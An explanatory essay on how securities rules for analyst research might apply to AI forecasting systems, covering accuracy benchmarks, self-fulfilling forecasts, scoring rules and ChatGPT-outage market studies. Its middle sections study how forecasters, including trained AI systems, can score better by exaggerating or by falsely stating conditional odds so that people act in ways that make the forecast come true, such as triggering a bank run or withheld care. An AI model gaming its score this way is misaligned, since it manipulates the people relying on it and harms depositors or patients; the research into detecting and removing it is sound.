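# What securities rules on market-moving research can teach about governing influential AI forecasts

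## Analyst research, AI forecasters and the rules that exist

Securities law governs the issue and trading of shares, bonds and other investments. It also covers people who publish opinions about what those investments will be worth, such as stock analysts, newsletter writers, short sellers and credit rating agencies. An analyst who predicts that a share will fall may well make it fall, because her readers sell. This is a reflexive forecast, meaning that publishing it changes the chance of the outcome it forecasts. Regulators in the United States and Europe have spent decades writing rules for people in her position.

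AI forecasting systems, most of which run on large language models, now give probabilities for future events to anyone who asks. As of late 2026, the best roughly match the best human forecasters, and banks and hedge funds pay for AI forecasts. The rules for analysts were written for people with a salary, an employer and perhaps some shares of their own. Nobody has settled how many of those rules suit a system that answers a question in five minutes, or the company that runs it.

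### Who writes research, and why it moves prices

Much of the best-known research comes from sell-side analysts, who work at firms that also broker trades or raise money for companies. Each analyst follows a group of companies, usually in one industry, estimates their future earnings and recommends that clients buy, hold or sell their shares. The firm earns most of its money from trading and from fees that companies pay it, rather than from the research. Newsletter writers earn their money from subscriptions. Activist short sellers borrow a company's shares, sell them, and publish a report arguing that the company is overvalued or fraudulent. If the price drops, they buy the shares back for less and keep the difference. Rating agencies such as Moody's, S&P Global and Fitch grade how likely a borrower is to repay its debts, and the borrower usually pays for the grade.

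Pension and mutual fund managers, hedge funds, private investors and the executives of the companies concerned all read this work. A report can move a price without containing any new facts. Suppose investors pay 20 times a company's expected annual earnings, and they expect $5 a share, so the share costs $100. A respected analyst cuts her estimate to $4.50 and most investors follow her. The price falls to $90 that morning, months before anyone learns what the company really earned. Investors who think she is wrong may sell as well, if they expect others to believe her. A fund whose mandate allows only highly rated bonds must sell a bond that loses its high rating, whatever its managers think of the downgrade. This is called mechanical reliance.

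Analysts' estimates also set the standard by which investors judge a company's results. Data firms such as FactSet and Zacks average these quarterly estimates into a consensus figure for each company. According to Roberts (2026) in *I tested an AI startup that claimed it could beat Wall Street*, investors push a share up when the company beats the consensus and a long way down when it misses. A company can therefore raise its profits and still lose value on the same morning because analysts expected more.

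### The regulators and their four tools

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a federal agency, writes and enforces rules for US securities markets. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body supervised by the SEC, sets rules for US brokerage firms and disciplines them. Most of the detailed rules on sell-side analysts come from FINRA. In the European Union, the Market Abuse Regulation, which took effect in July 2016, bans insider dealing and market manipulation. It also requires people who produce investment recommendations to present them objectively and disclose their interests. These duties can apply to an unlicensed person who publicly recommends buying a particular share. Credit rating agencies are regulated separately in both the US and the EU.

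Underneath the detail, the rules rely on four tools: separating people, disclosing interests, restricting trades and equalising access.

Separation keeps people who gain from a deal away from the people who write the research. At a US brokerage, investment bankers may not review or approve a report before publication, and the firm has to maintain an information barrier, meaning rules and systems that stop one department from influencing another or getting information from it. Disclosure leaves the conflict in place but lets readers know about it, for instance that the analyst owns shares in the company or that her firm has earned banking fees from it.

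Trading restrictions limit how the author and her firm may trade around publication. FINRA forbids a firm to adjust its own holdings because it knows what a forthcoming report will contain. Equal-access rules concern who receives information. Under the SEC's Regulation FD, in force since 2000, a company that gives an analyst material information (information a reasonable investor would consider important to a decision) must also give it to the public.

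All four tools regulate conduct around the forecast, and none requires the forecast to be right. An analyst can be wrong for her whole career without breaking a rule, as long as she believes what she writes, discloses her interests and follows the trading restrictions. Builders of AI systems compete on measured accuracy, which these rules do not cover.

### How an AI system turns a question into a probability

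A forecasting system takes a question that will have a definite answer by a set date, such as whether the US central bank will cut interest rates at its next meeting, and returns a probability between 0 and 1. The system uses a language model and reaches that number in several steps. Alur, Stadie and colleagues (2025) describe in *AIA Forecaster* the steps of a system they built at the hedge fund Bridgewater.

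The system starts several agents, which are copies of a model that can run their own searches. Each agent independently searches a news database, chooses each new search based on what it has found, and finishes with a probability and its written reasoning. A single run is unreliable because an agent may miss a crucial article or use the wrong base rate, the frequency with which events of that kind happen in general. Averaging many runs removes much of this noise, and the Bridgewater team found the plain average surprisingly hard to beat. When they had a model read all the forecasts and choose a final figure, accuracy fell because the model gave too much weight to outliers. They did better with a supervisor agent that looks for points on which the runs disagree, searches further to settle them, and then gives a combined probability.

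The last step is to correct language models' tendency to give probabilities too close to 0.5. Where the true chance is 0.85, for example, a model may give 0.6. The Bridgewater team thinks this probably comes from the stage of training in which people rate a model's answers. Engineers correct it with Platt scaling. They convert the probability *p* into log-odds, *L* = ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), replace *L* with *aL* + *b*, and convert back, choosing *a* and *b* to fit past questions whose answers they know. When *b* is zero, this raises the odds to the power *a*. With *a* = 2, a forecast of 0.6 becomes 0.69, 0.9 becomes 0.99, and 0.5 doesn't change. So the number a customer sees depends on choices by the firm that runs the system, including which news sources it searches, how many runs it combines and how strongly it adjusts the result.

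For *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (Astral Codex Ten, July 2026), Scott Alexander asked a commercial system from the start-up FutureSearch how likely it was that the rate of colds and similar infections in the US would halve by 2040. Within two minutes the system had launched three sub-agents and read 16 websites. After five minutes it answered 7% and listed 212 sources, at a cost of $8. A rival system, Preseen's, gave 8.8%, and a skilled human forecaster said 5–10%, depending on how one read the question. The agreement is reassuring about consistency, but nobody can check the answer until 2040.

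Besides FutureSearch and Preseen, the specialist sellers include Mantic, Cassi and Samaya, a financial start-up whose clients include banks and hedge funds. Bridgewater built its own forecaster. The field is easy to enter: hobbyists and students made several of the best bots in a tournament that Metaculus, an online forecasting platform, ran in early 2026. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) puts general chatbots about six months behind the specialists. Some builders also trade on their forecasts. For everyone else, the main change is that AI forecasts are much cheaper than those from a team of human experts, which costs thousands of dollars and takes weeks.

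### How accurate the systems are

AI forecasters are usually compared with superforecasters. The psychologist Philip Tetlock, who had earlier shown that credentialed experts predicted political events barely better than chance, gave this name to a small group of people who did markedly better. He is president of the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs ForecastBench, a benchmark that compares AI systems with superforecasters. It uses only questions whose answers nobody yet knows, so, as the research group Epoch AI points out, the answers cannot have been in any model's training data. Tests on past events lack this protection, so the Bridgewater team had to build checks to keep later news out of its searches.

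Harford (2026), in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, explains that a perfect forecaster scores 100 on the benchmark's index and one who answers 50% to everything scores 50. Both scores match the formula 100 × (1 − √*B*), where *B* is the average Brier score, the squared gap between the stated probability and what happened (1 or 0). Superforecasters score 68.9, the best specialised AI 68.8, ordinary people 62.8 on average, and language models with no special tuning a little over 61.

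In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute announced that several AI systems had matched the accuracy of superforecasters. *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* supports this with p-values, each the probability of a gap at least as large as the one observed if the system and the superforecasters were equally accurate. The p-value was 0.41 for Cassi's system, the leader, and about 0.15 for entries from xAI and Google DeepMind. None of these is low enough to reject equal accuracy, though a p-value of 0.15 also leaves room for a modest human lead. On questions from prediction markets and forecasting platforms, which often call for judgment about one-off events, Cassi's system was the first AI model to rank above the median superforecaster.

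The comparison is weakest on the human side. The Institute last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024, on different questions from those the systems answer now. It adjusts statistically for the difference in difficulty, but the Institute says this adjustment grows less reliable over time. Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' work and so has a stake in the answer, objects in *Not So Fast* that the people in the 2024 sample worked largely alone and rarely updated their forecasts. Superforecasters normally work in teams, which randomised trials have shown do better. The company also complains that some questions meant to test judgment, such as whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record, can be answered by looking them up in a database. Its earlier article, *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*, relays a worry that, with new systems entering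 every two weeks, one will eventually pass the human mark by chance.

These are fair objections to the word "parity". The point about teams matters most to a government or company that can afford one, and less to the person with $8, who would usually have no forecast otherwise. A new round of superforecasters would answer the complaint about the old baseline, and the Institute scheduled one for autumn 2026. In October Harford described the new human forecasts as still to come. Until the results arrive, the headline comparison relies on the 2024 sample.

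Metaculus avoids the problem by recruiting new human opponents each season. In the spring 2026 tournament, 173 bots answered 297 questions, and ten professional forecasters answered 99 of them, with their forecasts hidden from the bots. The professionals had three days for each question and the bots had an hour and a half. Metaculus used the other questions to pick the ten best bots, then compared them with the professionals as a team. On a question that turns out "yes", the bots' score is 100 × ln(bots' probability ÷ professionals' probability), so a negative average means the humans did better. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), published on 1 December, adds the latest season.

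| Season | Bot team's average score against the professionals | Statistically significant human lead? |
|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| Q2 2025 | −20.03 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No |

If every question were yes-or-no, the score for the second quarter of 2025 would mean that when the bots gave the eventual outcome a 50% chance, the professionals typically gave it 61%. By summer 2026, the professionals' figure in the same comparison was 50.1%. The best individuals still stand out, with humans taking the top four places on the combined summer leaderboard. In its reply to the July results, Good Judgment could still cite Metaculus's statement that professionals had led "by a large margin" in every contest, but the 2026 seasons no longer support that claim. Its other reservation about these tournaments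 still holds, since the questions all resolve within months.

de Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, reports a similar picture from the Metaculus Cup, an open contest in which bots held five of the top ten places in August, including first. He works with Preseen, though a year earlier he had written that language models could not compete with the best humans, and he still treats the Cup as closer to an exhibition match than a strict test. Whether the systems will now pull ahead is a separate dispute. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, whom Alexander quotes, expect AI never to beat trained humans by much at forecasting geopolitical events, because most of the remaining error is plain unpredictability. Alexander suspects they are wrong but knows of no decisive refutation, and he thinks two more years of results should settle it.

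Liquid markets are harder to beat than individual people. On 1,610 prediction-market questions, the Bridgewater system was slightly less accurate than the market consensus, although combining its forecasts with the market's gave better results than the market alone. Dominus (2026) calculated in *The Copier Line* that none of the 527 forecasters on ForecastBench by August had reliably beaten the market price they were shown, so it is unclear how much the systems simply copy that price.

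An AI has already beaten stock analysts, though, in a public test of predicting company results. Samaya told Roberts, an editor at *Fortune*, that it could do this better than Wall Street, and he had it file forecasts for 50 large companies at least a day before each reported its third-quarter results for 2026. Samaya came closer than the analysts' consensus for 40 of them. For the software company Palantir, it forecast revenue of $2.30 billion against the analysts' $2.18 billion, and the true figure was $2.31 billion. A result this lopsided would occur about once in 80,000 tries if each company were an independent coin toss, but the same economic surprises affect many companies in a quarter, and a single season is a small sample. Samaya did worst on very large companies such as Amazon and Google. Its chief executive, Maithra Raghu, attributes this to the volume of private research on them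 that the system had not seen.

Almost all of this evidence concerns unconditional questions about what will happen. People who want advice tend to ask what will happen *if* they do something, and there is little evidence on these conditional questions. Alexander reports that when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year earlier, the AI systems of the time did significantly worse than on ordinary questions. The experts he spoke to thought the systems were still behind top superforecasters on conditional questions in November 2026, and they expected a proper measurement within a few months.

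## Forecasts that change what they predict

ForecastBench and the Metaculus tournaments grade forecasts as though nobody acts on them. That assumption is safe enough for a tournament entry, which few people see before the event. But when a large audience consults the same system and moves money because of its answer, the event depends partly on the forecast, and the usual ways of telling a good forecast from a bad one become less reliable.

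A forecast can move a price without changing the event it describes. Suppose an analyst counts the cars outside a retailer's shops in satellite photographs and predicts that this quarter's sales will be down 5%. The share price drops the same day, but the quarter's sales do not change, because the customers have already shopped. She has revealed information early, and the price would have dropped anyway when the company reported. Now suppose the retailer's suppliers read her report and stop delivering on credit. The shelves empty, and next quarter's sales fall as a result. A forecast is reflexive if publishing it changes the chance of the event it predicts, so her report was reflexive as a forecast of next quarter.

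A forecast can make the outcome it predicts more or less likely. Levmore (2026) points out in *Capital Markets and Oracles* that if the Federal Reserve predicted a recession, firms would build fewer factories and a recession would become more likely. But a teacher who warns a student of failure may frighten the student into studying and passing. Machine-learning researchers study both effects as performative prediction.

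### When a public forecast can be correct

A forecaster publishes a probability *p* for an event, and *f*(*p*) is the true chance of the event once people have read the forecast. The forecast is correct if *p* = *f*(*p*), which makes *p* a fixed point of *f*. Publishing a forecast of an eclipse doesn't affect the eclipse, so *f* is constant and there is one correct forecast. For a reflexive forecast, there may be one correct value, several or none.

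Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, trace the problem to the economist Oskar Morgenstern, who argued in 1928 that an authoritative economic forecast would cause activity that made it wrong. Correcting for the public's reaction seems not to help, because people then react to the adjusted forecast and make that wrong too. Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani describe this regress in *Reflexive Prediction*, a reply to a critic of their earlier work.

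Suppose a port has an 80% chance of congestion next week if nobody gives a warning. Shippers who read a warning divert cargo, and each percentage point in the published forecast lowers the chance of congestion by half a point. The true chance is then *f*(*p*) = 0.8 − 0.5*p*, where *p* is the published forecast. If a forecaster publishes 80%, the true chance is 40%. If she allows for this and publishes 40% instead, the true chance is 60%, and if she publishes 60%, it is 50%. Repeated corrections bring the forecast closer to 53.3%, which is accurate when published. If shippers reacted more strongly, the corrections might swing back and forth forever, although a correct forecast would still exist.

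Grunberg and Modigliani, writing about prices, and Herbert Simon, writing about elections, showed in 1954 that there is always a number *p* for which *f*(*p*) = *p* if the outcome lies within limits, as a probability does, and *f* is continuous, meaning that it has no sudden jumps. For a single probability, *f*(*p*) cannot be lower than *p* when *p* is 0, or higher than *p* when *p* is 1. The gap *f*(*p*) − *p* therefore starts at zero or above and ends at zero or below, so if it never jumps, it must equal zero somewhere.

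The proof establishes that a correct forecast exists, but the forecaster may be unable to find it. Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, objects that she has to know *f*, including how far the public will believe her, and may never learn it. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, showed that under uncertainty a statistically correct public prediction may not exist unless the forecaster uses only a very narrow class of data, even in an otherwise well-behaved economy.

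Even a correct forecast can do harm. *Real-Life Examples of Prediction Systems Interfering with the Real World*, an online collection of cases, quotes Simon on this point. A pollster can always find a prediction that comes true without changing who wins, but there may also be predictions that come true and make the other candidate win.

Critics have objected to the continuity assumption in particular. *Epistemic Limits of Empirical Finance* (2023) cites the view that the 1954 result rarely applies because real social behaviour is so unlike the smooth reactions it assumes. People and institutions often change what they do abruptly, at a threshold. Hudson (2025), in *Joint Scoring Rules*, describes a hospital that gives extra care to patients whose predicted chance of dying is above 70%. One type of patient has a 90% chance of dying without the extra care and a 20% chance with it. If the hospital's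 forecast for such a patient is 70% or lower, the actual chance is 90%, and if the forecast is higher, the actual chance is 20%. No published forecast can be correct, so there is no fixed point.

Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, gets round this without requiring continuity by having the forecaster randomise. In the hospital case, she could publish exactly 70% for five patients in seven and slightly above 70% for the other two. The average death rate across all seven is then (5 × 90% + 2 × 20%) ÷ 7 = 70%. An auditor who looked up everyone with a forecast of about 70% would find that 70% of them had died, and would call the system well calibrated. Yet no individual patient had a 70% chance of dying, and five in seven went without care that would probably have saved them. Perdomo proves that a forecaster can always find calibrated predictions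 efficiently from data, but that such predictions can explain none of the variation in outcomes.

Real forecasts also defeat themselves by provoking a response. A projection made in the summer of 2014 showed 1.4 million Ebola cases by early 2015. According to an account quoted in *Real-Life Examples*, the figure was a gross overestimate but helped set off the international response that prevented the worst case. The projection assumed no further intervention, so it may not have been a bad forecast of what would have happened if nobody had acted.

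### A bank that fails because of a forecast

Suppose a widely consulted service forecasts the chance that a particular bank will fail this month. If the service publishes a figure below 30%, depositors leave their money in the bank, and the true chance of failure is 20%. If it publishes 30% or more, they rush to withdraw. The bank has lent out most of the money and cannot repay everyone at once, so the chance of failure rises to 95%.

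Here *f* jumps at 30%, and there are two fixed points, so the service would be right if it published either 20% or 95%. The expected Brier score, where lower is better, is better at 95%. It equals (*p* − *f*)² + *f*(1 − *f*). The first term is the forecaster's error, which is zero at both fixed points. The second measures how unpredictable the event is, and it shrinks as the true chance approaches 0 or 1.

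| Published chance of failure | What depositors do | True chance | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | Stay | 20% | 0.16 |
| 29% | Stay | 20% | 0.168 |
| 30% | Run | 95% | 0.47 |
| 95% | Run | 95% | 0.0475 |

The forecast that causes the run gets the best score. Suppose two services each cover 100 banks like this one. If the first publishes a 20% chance of failure for each bank, about 20 fail. If the second publishes 95%, about 95 fail, roughly 75 more than if it had published 20%. Both are perfectly calibrated, but the second's Brier score is less than a third of the first's (lower is better), so a customer comparing their records would pick the second.

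The example is deliberately crude, since deposit insurance exists partly to stop depositors from running, and real depositors do not all act at one number. But smoothing the response doesn't remove the problem. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) gives a bank-run case in which *f* is continuous and the fixed points are 10%, 60% and 90%. The middle one is a tipping point. If the forecaster starts a little below 60% and keeps updating to match the public's reaction, her forecasts fall to 10%, and if she starts a little above, they rise to 90%.

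### What accuracy scores reward

A proper scoring rule, such as the Brier score, grades probabilities so that a forecaster gets her best expected score by stating what she really believes. This guarantee holds only if the forecast does not affect the event. In the bank example, the forecaster can be honest at either fixed point, but the score gives her a reason to prefer one of them.

Oesterheld and colleagues prove that every strictly proper scoring rule can also reward inaccuracy. For each rule, there are situations with a single fixed point (only one forecast that would be accurate once published) where the forecaster scores better by publishing a different number. When the outcome responds smoothly to the forecast, and under fairly mild assumptions, the best-scoring number is almost never a fixed point.

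A forecaster whose forecast influences the outcome can sometimes improve her expected score by exaggerating. Suppose some investors follow a published forecast of whether a start-up will complete its funding round, so that each extra point in the forecast raises the chance of completion by a quarter of a point. Suppose also that the fixed point is 80%, meaning that publishing 80% makes the true chance 80%. Publishing 80% then gives an expected Brier score of 0.16, where lower is better. Publishing 95% raises the true chance only to about 84%, an exaggeration of 11 points, but improves the expected score to 0.149. The exaggeration worsens her score a little, but the higher chance of completion makes the outcome easier to predict, which improves her score more. For a yes-or-no question under the Brier score, the exaggeration that gives the best expected score is no larger than the strength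 of the influence (here a quarter) times the distance of the forecast from 50%. A forecaster with little influence therefore has little reason to exaggerate.

The team also simulated 948 random cases with five possible outcomes. The straight-line distance between the best-scoring list of probabilities and the true list averaged 0.10. These are toy cases, with responses drawn at random rather than measured in a market.

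Changing the scoring rule helps only in part. For yes-or-no questions, the team found rules that make the error arbitrarily small, provided the forecaster's influence has a known limit. These rules reward accuracy far more at some probabilities than at others. The team compares this to paying a human forecaster millions of dollars for accuracy near two-thirds and a few cents for accuracy near one-half. Such a rule still favours one fixed point over another. A designer could choose a rule that favours the bank's survival, but it would then reward a particular outcome as well as accuracy. With three or more outcomes, no proper scoring rule can make the error arbitrarily small.

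Another approach is for the developer to train the system by treating the current chance of the event as given, adjusting the forecast to match it, observing how the chance has changed, and adjusting again. Under suitable conditions the forecast settles on a fixed point, and which one it reaches depends on where it starts. In the bank example, a system that starts below 30% ends at 20%, and one that starts at 30% or above ends at 95%. Training no longer rewards the system for causing a run, but it doesn't reward the system for avoiding one either.

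AI forecasting systems may not have any such motive to begin with. A system trained only on past events gets no reward for influence, since its answers cannot change what has already happened. Hudson lists several ways the incentive could return. A system might search for the answer with the highest expected score, or carry habits from historical data into a setting where its answers affect events. Commercial competition could also restore the incentive. If customers keep buying from the services with the best published records, they will favour some whose records are good because their forecasts made events more predictable, even if nobody intends this.

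### Forecasts conditional on the response

One remedy is to publish a separate probability for each way depositors might respond, instead of a single number. The service could state that the bank has a 20% chance of failing if depositors stay and a 95% chance if they run. Both statements are true whatever depositors do after reading them.

*Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) works out when this succeeds. The forecast must influence the event only through the condition. If other banks also stop lending to this bank after reading the forecast, the 20% figure is wrong even when depositors stay, and the forecaster must add the other banks' response to the condition. The paper's pandemic example is similar to the hospital example. A forecast of many Covid-19 cases leads officials to impose social distancing,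 which prevents the cases, while a forecast of few cases leads them to do nothing. A correct forecast has to give both outcomes, many cases without distancing and few with it.

Conditional forecasts are less convenient to use. A depositor, for example, mostly wants to know whether other depositors will run, which the conditional forecast does not predict. AI systems have also done much worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones in the limited testing so far.

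The old scoring problem also returns, because only one of the conditions happens. In the hospital case, an honest forecaster would state a 90% chance of death without extra care and 20% with it. The hospital would give the care, and her expected Brier score would be 0.16. If she instead claimed 95% with the care, the hospital would withhold it. Her 90% forecast would then be correct, her expected score would improve to 0.09, and nobody would test the false claim about the care. Boeken and colleagues prove that ordinary scoring rules cannot prevent this kind of manipulation in general, and they offer two repairs.

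The first is to pay the forecaster according to how well things turn out for the person she advises, with a small bonus for accuracy. This works when she has one client with a known goal, and when the bonus is no larger than the known margin by which the best decision beats the next best. A hospital might meet these conditions, but the readers of a public forecast about a bank include depositors, shareholders and short sellers, who want different things.

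The other repair is to deduct the part of the score that comes from unpredictability, leaving only the forecaster's error. In the bank example, forecasts of 20% and 95% would then earn the same perfect score, and the reward for causing a run would disappear. But the scorer has to estimate the true chance from repeated cases, with at least two outcomes under each condition. A lender with thousands of similar borrowers can do that, but there are no repeated cases for the failure of a particular bank.

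### Scoring forecasters against each other

Hudson proposes using two or more forecasters and grading each by her own score minus the average score of the others, so the grades always add up to zero. If one forecaster steers events towards something easy to predict, the others find it easy too, and she gains nothing.

The person asking also needs a rule for handling disagreement. In one version, she believes the most favourable forecast for each option and picks the option that looks best. Suppose one forecaster falsely tells the hospital that extra care raises the chance of death to 95%, while a rival says 20%. The hospital believes the 20% and gives the care, and the liar loses points to the rival. Exaggerating the benefits also fails, because the hospital then takes that option and a rival who described it accurately scores better. Hudson proves that in every equilibrium the person asking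 picks the option she would have picked with full knowledge. He also proves that, among scoring rules that treat all outcomes alike, only zero-sum scores of this form can achieve this result.

He tested the idea on small models in an artificial setting with eight possible actions and eight possible outcomes. When ordinary training let the model benefit from its influence, its accuracy across all the actions rose and then dropped sharply, and the user's results stopped improving. With zero-sum training, both kept rising. Zero-sum training also removed manipulation that a model had already learned, and one version did so faster than just removing the incentive.

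The proofs assume that all the forecasters know the same things. If one of them understood bank runs better than her rivals did, she would still gain from a run, because she would then be competing on the subject she knows best. The forecasts must also be conditional, because relative scoring of ordinary forecasts can make the problem worse. Suppose one service puts the chance that the bank fails at 20%, a rival puts it at 95%, and the rival's figure starts a run that makes failure 95% likely. The rival's expected Brier score is 0.0475 and the first service's is 0.61, where lower is better, so the rival wins by making the other forecast wrong. Metaculus's comparison of bots with professionals is also a relative score, though it does little harm where few people act on the forecasts.

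Joint scoring also needs someone who both commissions the forecasts and makes the decision. Depositors decide separately and don't commit to a rule. A deposit insurer choosing whether to guarantee a bank's deposits could use the method, as could a company choosing between two projects.

### Why nobody gets the blame

King and Mertens (2023), in *Self-fulfilling Prophecy in Practical and Automated Prediction*, explain why people rarely catch self-fulfilling forecasts. An ordinary mistake shows up when the event goes the other way, but a forecast that makes itself come true matches the event, so the outcome doesn't reveal the problem.

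They illustrate this with police captains who receive daily predictions of where crime will be high. Unknown to everyone, a software fault has made the predictions random. One captain sends extra officers to the predicted areas, and because more officers record more crime, the predictions appear to work. Another keeps her patrols as they were, sees that the predictions are no better than chance, and can ask the data scientists what has gone wrong. The captain who relies more on the predictions is less likely to discover the fault.

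It is also hard to hold anyone to account. The forecaster will say that she only predicted the outcome, and the people who acted on the forecast will say that they were preparing for something they expected to happen. In the bank example both answers are reasonable, because the service reported a correct probability and each depositor protected her savings. Working out the harm is difficult too, because some banks would have failed anyway. King and Mertens count a forecast as self-fulfilling even if the bank would have failed without it, as long as the forecast actually caused the failure, and they note that it is often hard to say what would have happened otherwise.

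Reputation makes this worse because, Levmore argues, people wrongly credit forecasters for self-fulfilling predictions and doubt them for self-defeating ones. For example, if Warren Buffett declared private equity overpriced and investors withdrew, private equity firms would have less money and spend it only on their best prospects, so their returns would rise. Buffett would look mistaken, though his remark caused the improvement. Levmore calls this account theoretical and doubts that anyone could test it properly.

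He prefers to test a forecaster by having her make predictions in secret, so that nobody can react. King and Mertens similarly suggest controlled studies, where feasible, in which one group does not use the predictions. A forecasting service could run a similar test by withholding a random share of its forecasts and comparing outcomes with and without publication. In the bank example, forecasts of 95% would come true 95% of the time when published and 20% of the time when withheld. The comparison would work for many small events but poorly for rare, large ones.

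Monetary policy is a large case of this kind. *AI-based forecasting and market expectations* (Beretta, Dianova and colleagues, 2025) sets out a model in which widely available AI forecasts shape what people expect from central banks, and those expectations become self-fulfilling. For example, if most traders consult a few similar systems that all put the chance of a rate cut at 90%, they will price it in, and a central bank that wants to avoid a shock may find it easier to cut. The paper discusses eight strategies for central banks and recommends that they treat the issue as a priority. Its model is conceptual, so it shows how such a loop could arise, not that one has. How much AI already moves trading still has to be measured.

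### A sincere forecast under securities law

The service that publishes 95% believes the number, and the number is correct. It holds no position in the bank, has no investment bankers to please, does not trade before publication, and gives every reader the forecast at the same moment. The rules for analysts on separation, disclosure of interests, trading and equal access would therefore require no change from it. Equal access might even speed up the run, since it lets every depositor act on the same morning. A shareholder who sued for fraud would need a false or misleading statement, and the forecast, the obvious candidate, turned out to be true.

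Securities law is easier to apply when there is a problem besides the forecast's influence. If the service had bet on the bank's collapse, its conflict of interest and its trades would matter regardless of the forecast's merits. Regulators can also change contracts that force investors to sell after a downgrade, because those contracts specify the response in advance. The remaining case is a forecaster who has done nothing wrong and whose audience is free to ignore her.

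Disclosure rules adapt most naturally. A regulator could require a widely followed service to publish the conditional figures. Readers would then learn that the bank has only a 20% chance of failing if depositors stay, an important fact that the 95% figure omits. This might not stop the run, because a depositor who knows that the danger comes from other depositors still has to guess what they will do, and if she expects them to leave, she should leave first. Levmore makes the same point about recessions. A business owner who understands that the prediction is self-fulfilling will still cut back, because she expects others to believe it.

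A stronger rule that made forecasters liable for the runs they cause would also penalize people whose warnings are valuable. Suppose a second service publishes a 95% forecast for a bank that is already insolvent. Depositors run and the bank fails, as in the first case, but this forecast exposed a loss that already existed. Because the outcomes are the same, anyone judging the two services would have to work out what would have happened if neither had published.

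## How far AI forecasts already move markets and opinions

The bank in the last example failed because depositors acted on one published number. Most published opinions about real companies have far less influence. The longest record of that influence comes from stock analysts, so it is a useful benchmark for AI.

### How often an analyst moves a price

Womack (1996), in *Do Brokerage Analysts' Recommendations Have Investment Value?*, studied new buy and sell recommendations from major US brokerage firms. Prices moved sharply when the recommendations came out, though few coincided with fresh news or gave investors new facts. Prices then kept drifting the same way, rising a further 2.4% on average over a short period after buy recommendations and falling another 9.1% over six months after sell recommendations. If analysts had simply pushed prices to the wrong level, the prices should have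 reversed, so Womack concluded that analysts have some skill. Economists now apply the same test, whether a price move lasts or reverses, to trading that follows AI advice.

Analyst recommendations vary widely in how much they move prices. On 15 August 2007 Kenneth Bruce, an analyst at Merrill Lynch, downgraded the mortgage lender Countrywide, and its shares fell 13% that day. Such cases are rare. Loh and Stulz (2010), in *When are Analyst Recommendation Changes Influential?*, examined US recommendation changes from 1994 to 2006 and found that the median downgrade moved the price by about 1%, too little to tell from noise in a single share. They counted a change as influential only if the price moved in the recommended direction over two days, relative to similar companies, by more than its usual fluctuations could explain. They also excluded days on which the company itself had news. About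 12% of the changes passed, compared with at most 5% expected by chance, and one analyst in four never made an influential change.

The content of an analyst's report only partly explains how far share prices move in response. When Meredith Whitney of CIBC downgraded Citigroup in November 2007, the shares fell 6.9% and the chief executive left two days later, although other analysts had published similar downgrades in the weeks before. Calls had more effect if they came from a highly ranked analyst, departed from the consensus or concerned a smaller company. However, Altinkilic and Hansen, cited by Loh and Stulz, found that the average recommendation revision has no economically meaningful effect once they exclude those that merely follow company news. Loh and Stulz accept that most recommendations are uninformative but argue that a minority are influential.

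### When ChatGPT stops working

A chatbot's influence is harder to measure because it publishes no dated report. Thousands of people ask it different questions throughout the day, and nobody can isolate how the price reacted to one answer. Economists have instead studied trading during ChatGPT outages. If trading changes during an outage whose cause has nothing to do with the market, then access to the chatbot was probably affecting trading.

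Cheng, Lin and Zhao (2025), in *Does generative AI facilitate investor trading?*, identified eight major ChatGPT outages during US trading hours between February and August 2023, lasting from 18 minutes to four hours. Trading volume fell during these outages by roughly 10% of its average level, a large effect for a product less than a year old. According to Chong's *Generative AI and the stock market*, an article from the researchers' university, the drop appeared only about 30 minutes into an outage, which suggests people were using ChatGPT to digest information rather than to place orders. The effect was stronger for companies that had just released news and for those with many institutional owners that trade frequently.

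*When ChatGPT Stops Talking* (Xiaoxue He, 2026) uses a larger set of 21 full outages from 2023 and 2024 and focuses on retail investors, individuals who trade for themselves. It compares each five-minute interval in an outage with the same time of day, for the same share, on the previous five trading days, which removes differences between companies and the usual daily pattern of trading. The final sample has about 1.56 million observations on 2,340 shares.

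| Measure | Change during outages |
|---|---|
| Retail trading volume | −5.6% |
| Number of retail trades | −6.3% |
| Price impact (how far a trade moves the price) | −15% |
| Effective spread (the cost of trading at once) | −4.4% |
| Volatility specific to one company | −12.1% |
| Volatility shared across an industry | −20.6% |
| Volatility shared across the whole market | −27.5% |

The main evidence that ChatGPT makes investors think alike is that the shared part of volatility fell most during its outages. The strongest common pattern in share prices accounted for 17.0% of their five-minute movements across the market in ordinary hours and 11.4% during outages. Trading volume that news and past behaviour could not explain, a standard proxy for disagreement, rose during outages. On this account, individual investors' mistakes used to cancel out, but when investors consult the same chatbot,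 their mistakes go in the same direction and move the whole market.

Several checks support the basic design. Leaving out days with company news or major economic announcements barely changed the fall in retail trading, and shifting each outage to a day earlier produced no significant effect. OpenAI gave enough detail to identify a cause for 11 of the outages, and all 11 causes were technical.

Xiaoxue He sets out the study's limits. It covers only shares that retail investors trade actively, and only ChatGPT, so if some investors switched to a rival during an outage, it understates the effect of AI as a whole. It has no record of what people asked or what ChatGPT answered, and no data linking individuals' use of the chatbot to their trades. The size of the effects is also puzzling, because a 5.6% fall in retail trading is a small change to cause a 27.5% fall in market-wide volatility. Cheng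 and colleagues found that trading fell more among professionals, which may explain part of the fall in volatility.

### Better informed, or merely alike

Cheng and colleagues also found that price impact and return variance fell during outages, but they interpreted this in the opposite way. Trades move prices more when some traders are better informed than others, so a quieter market may have fewer informed traders. Lower volatility is consistent with either interpretation, so it matters what happens to prices afterwards.

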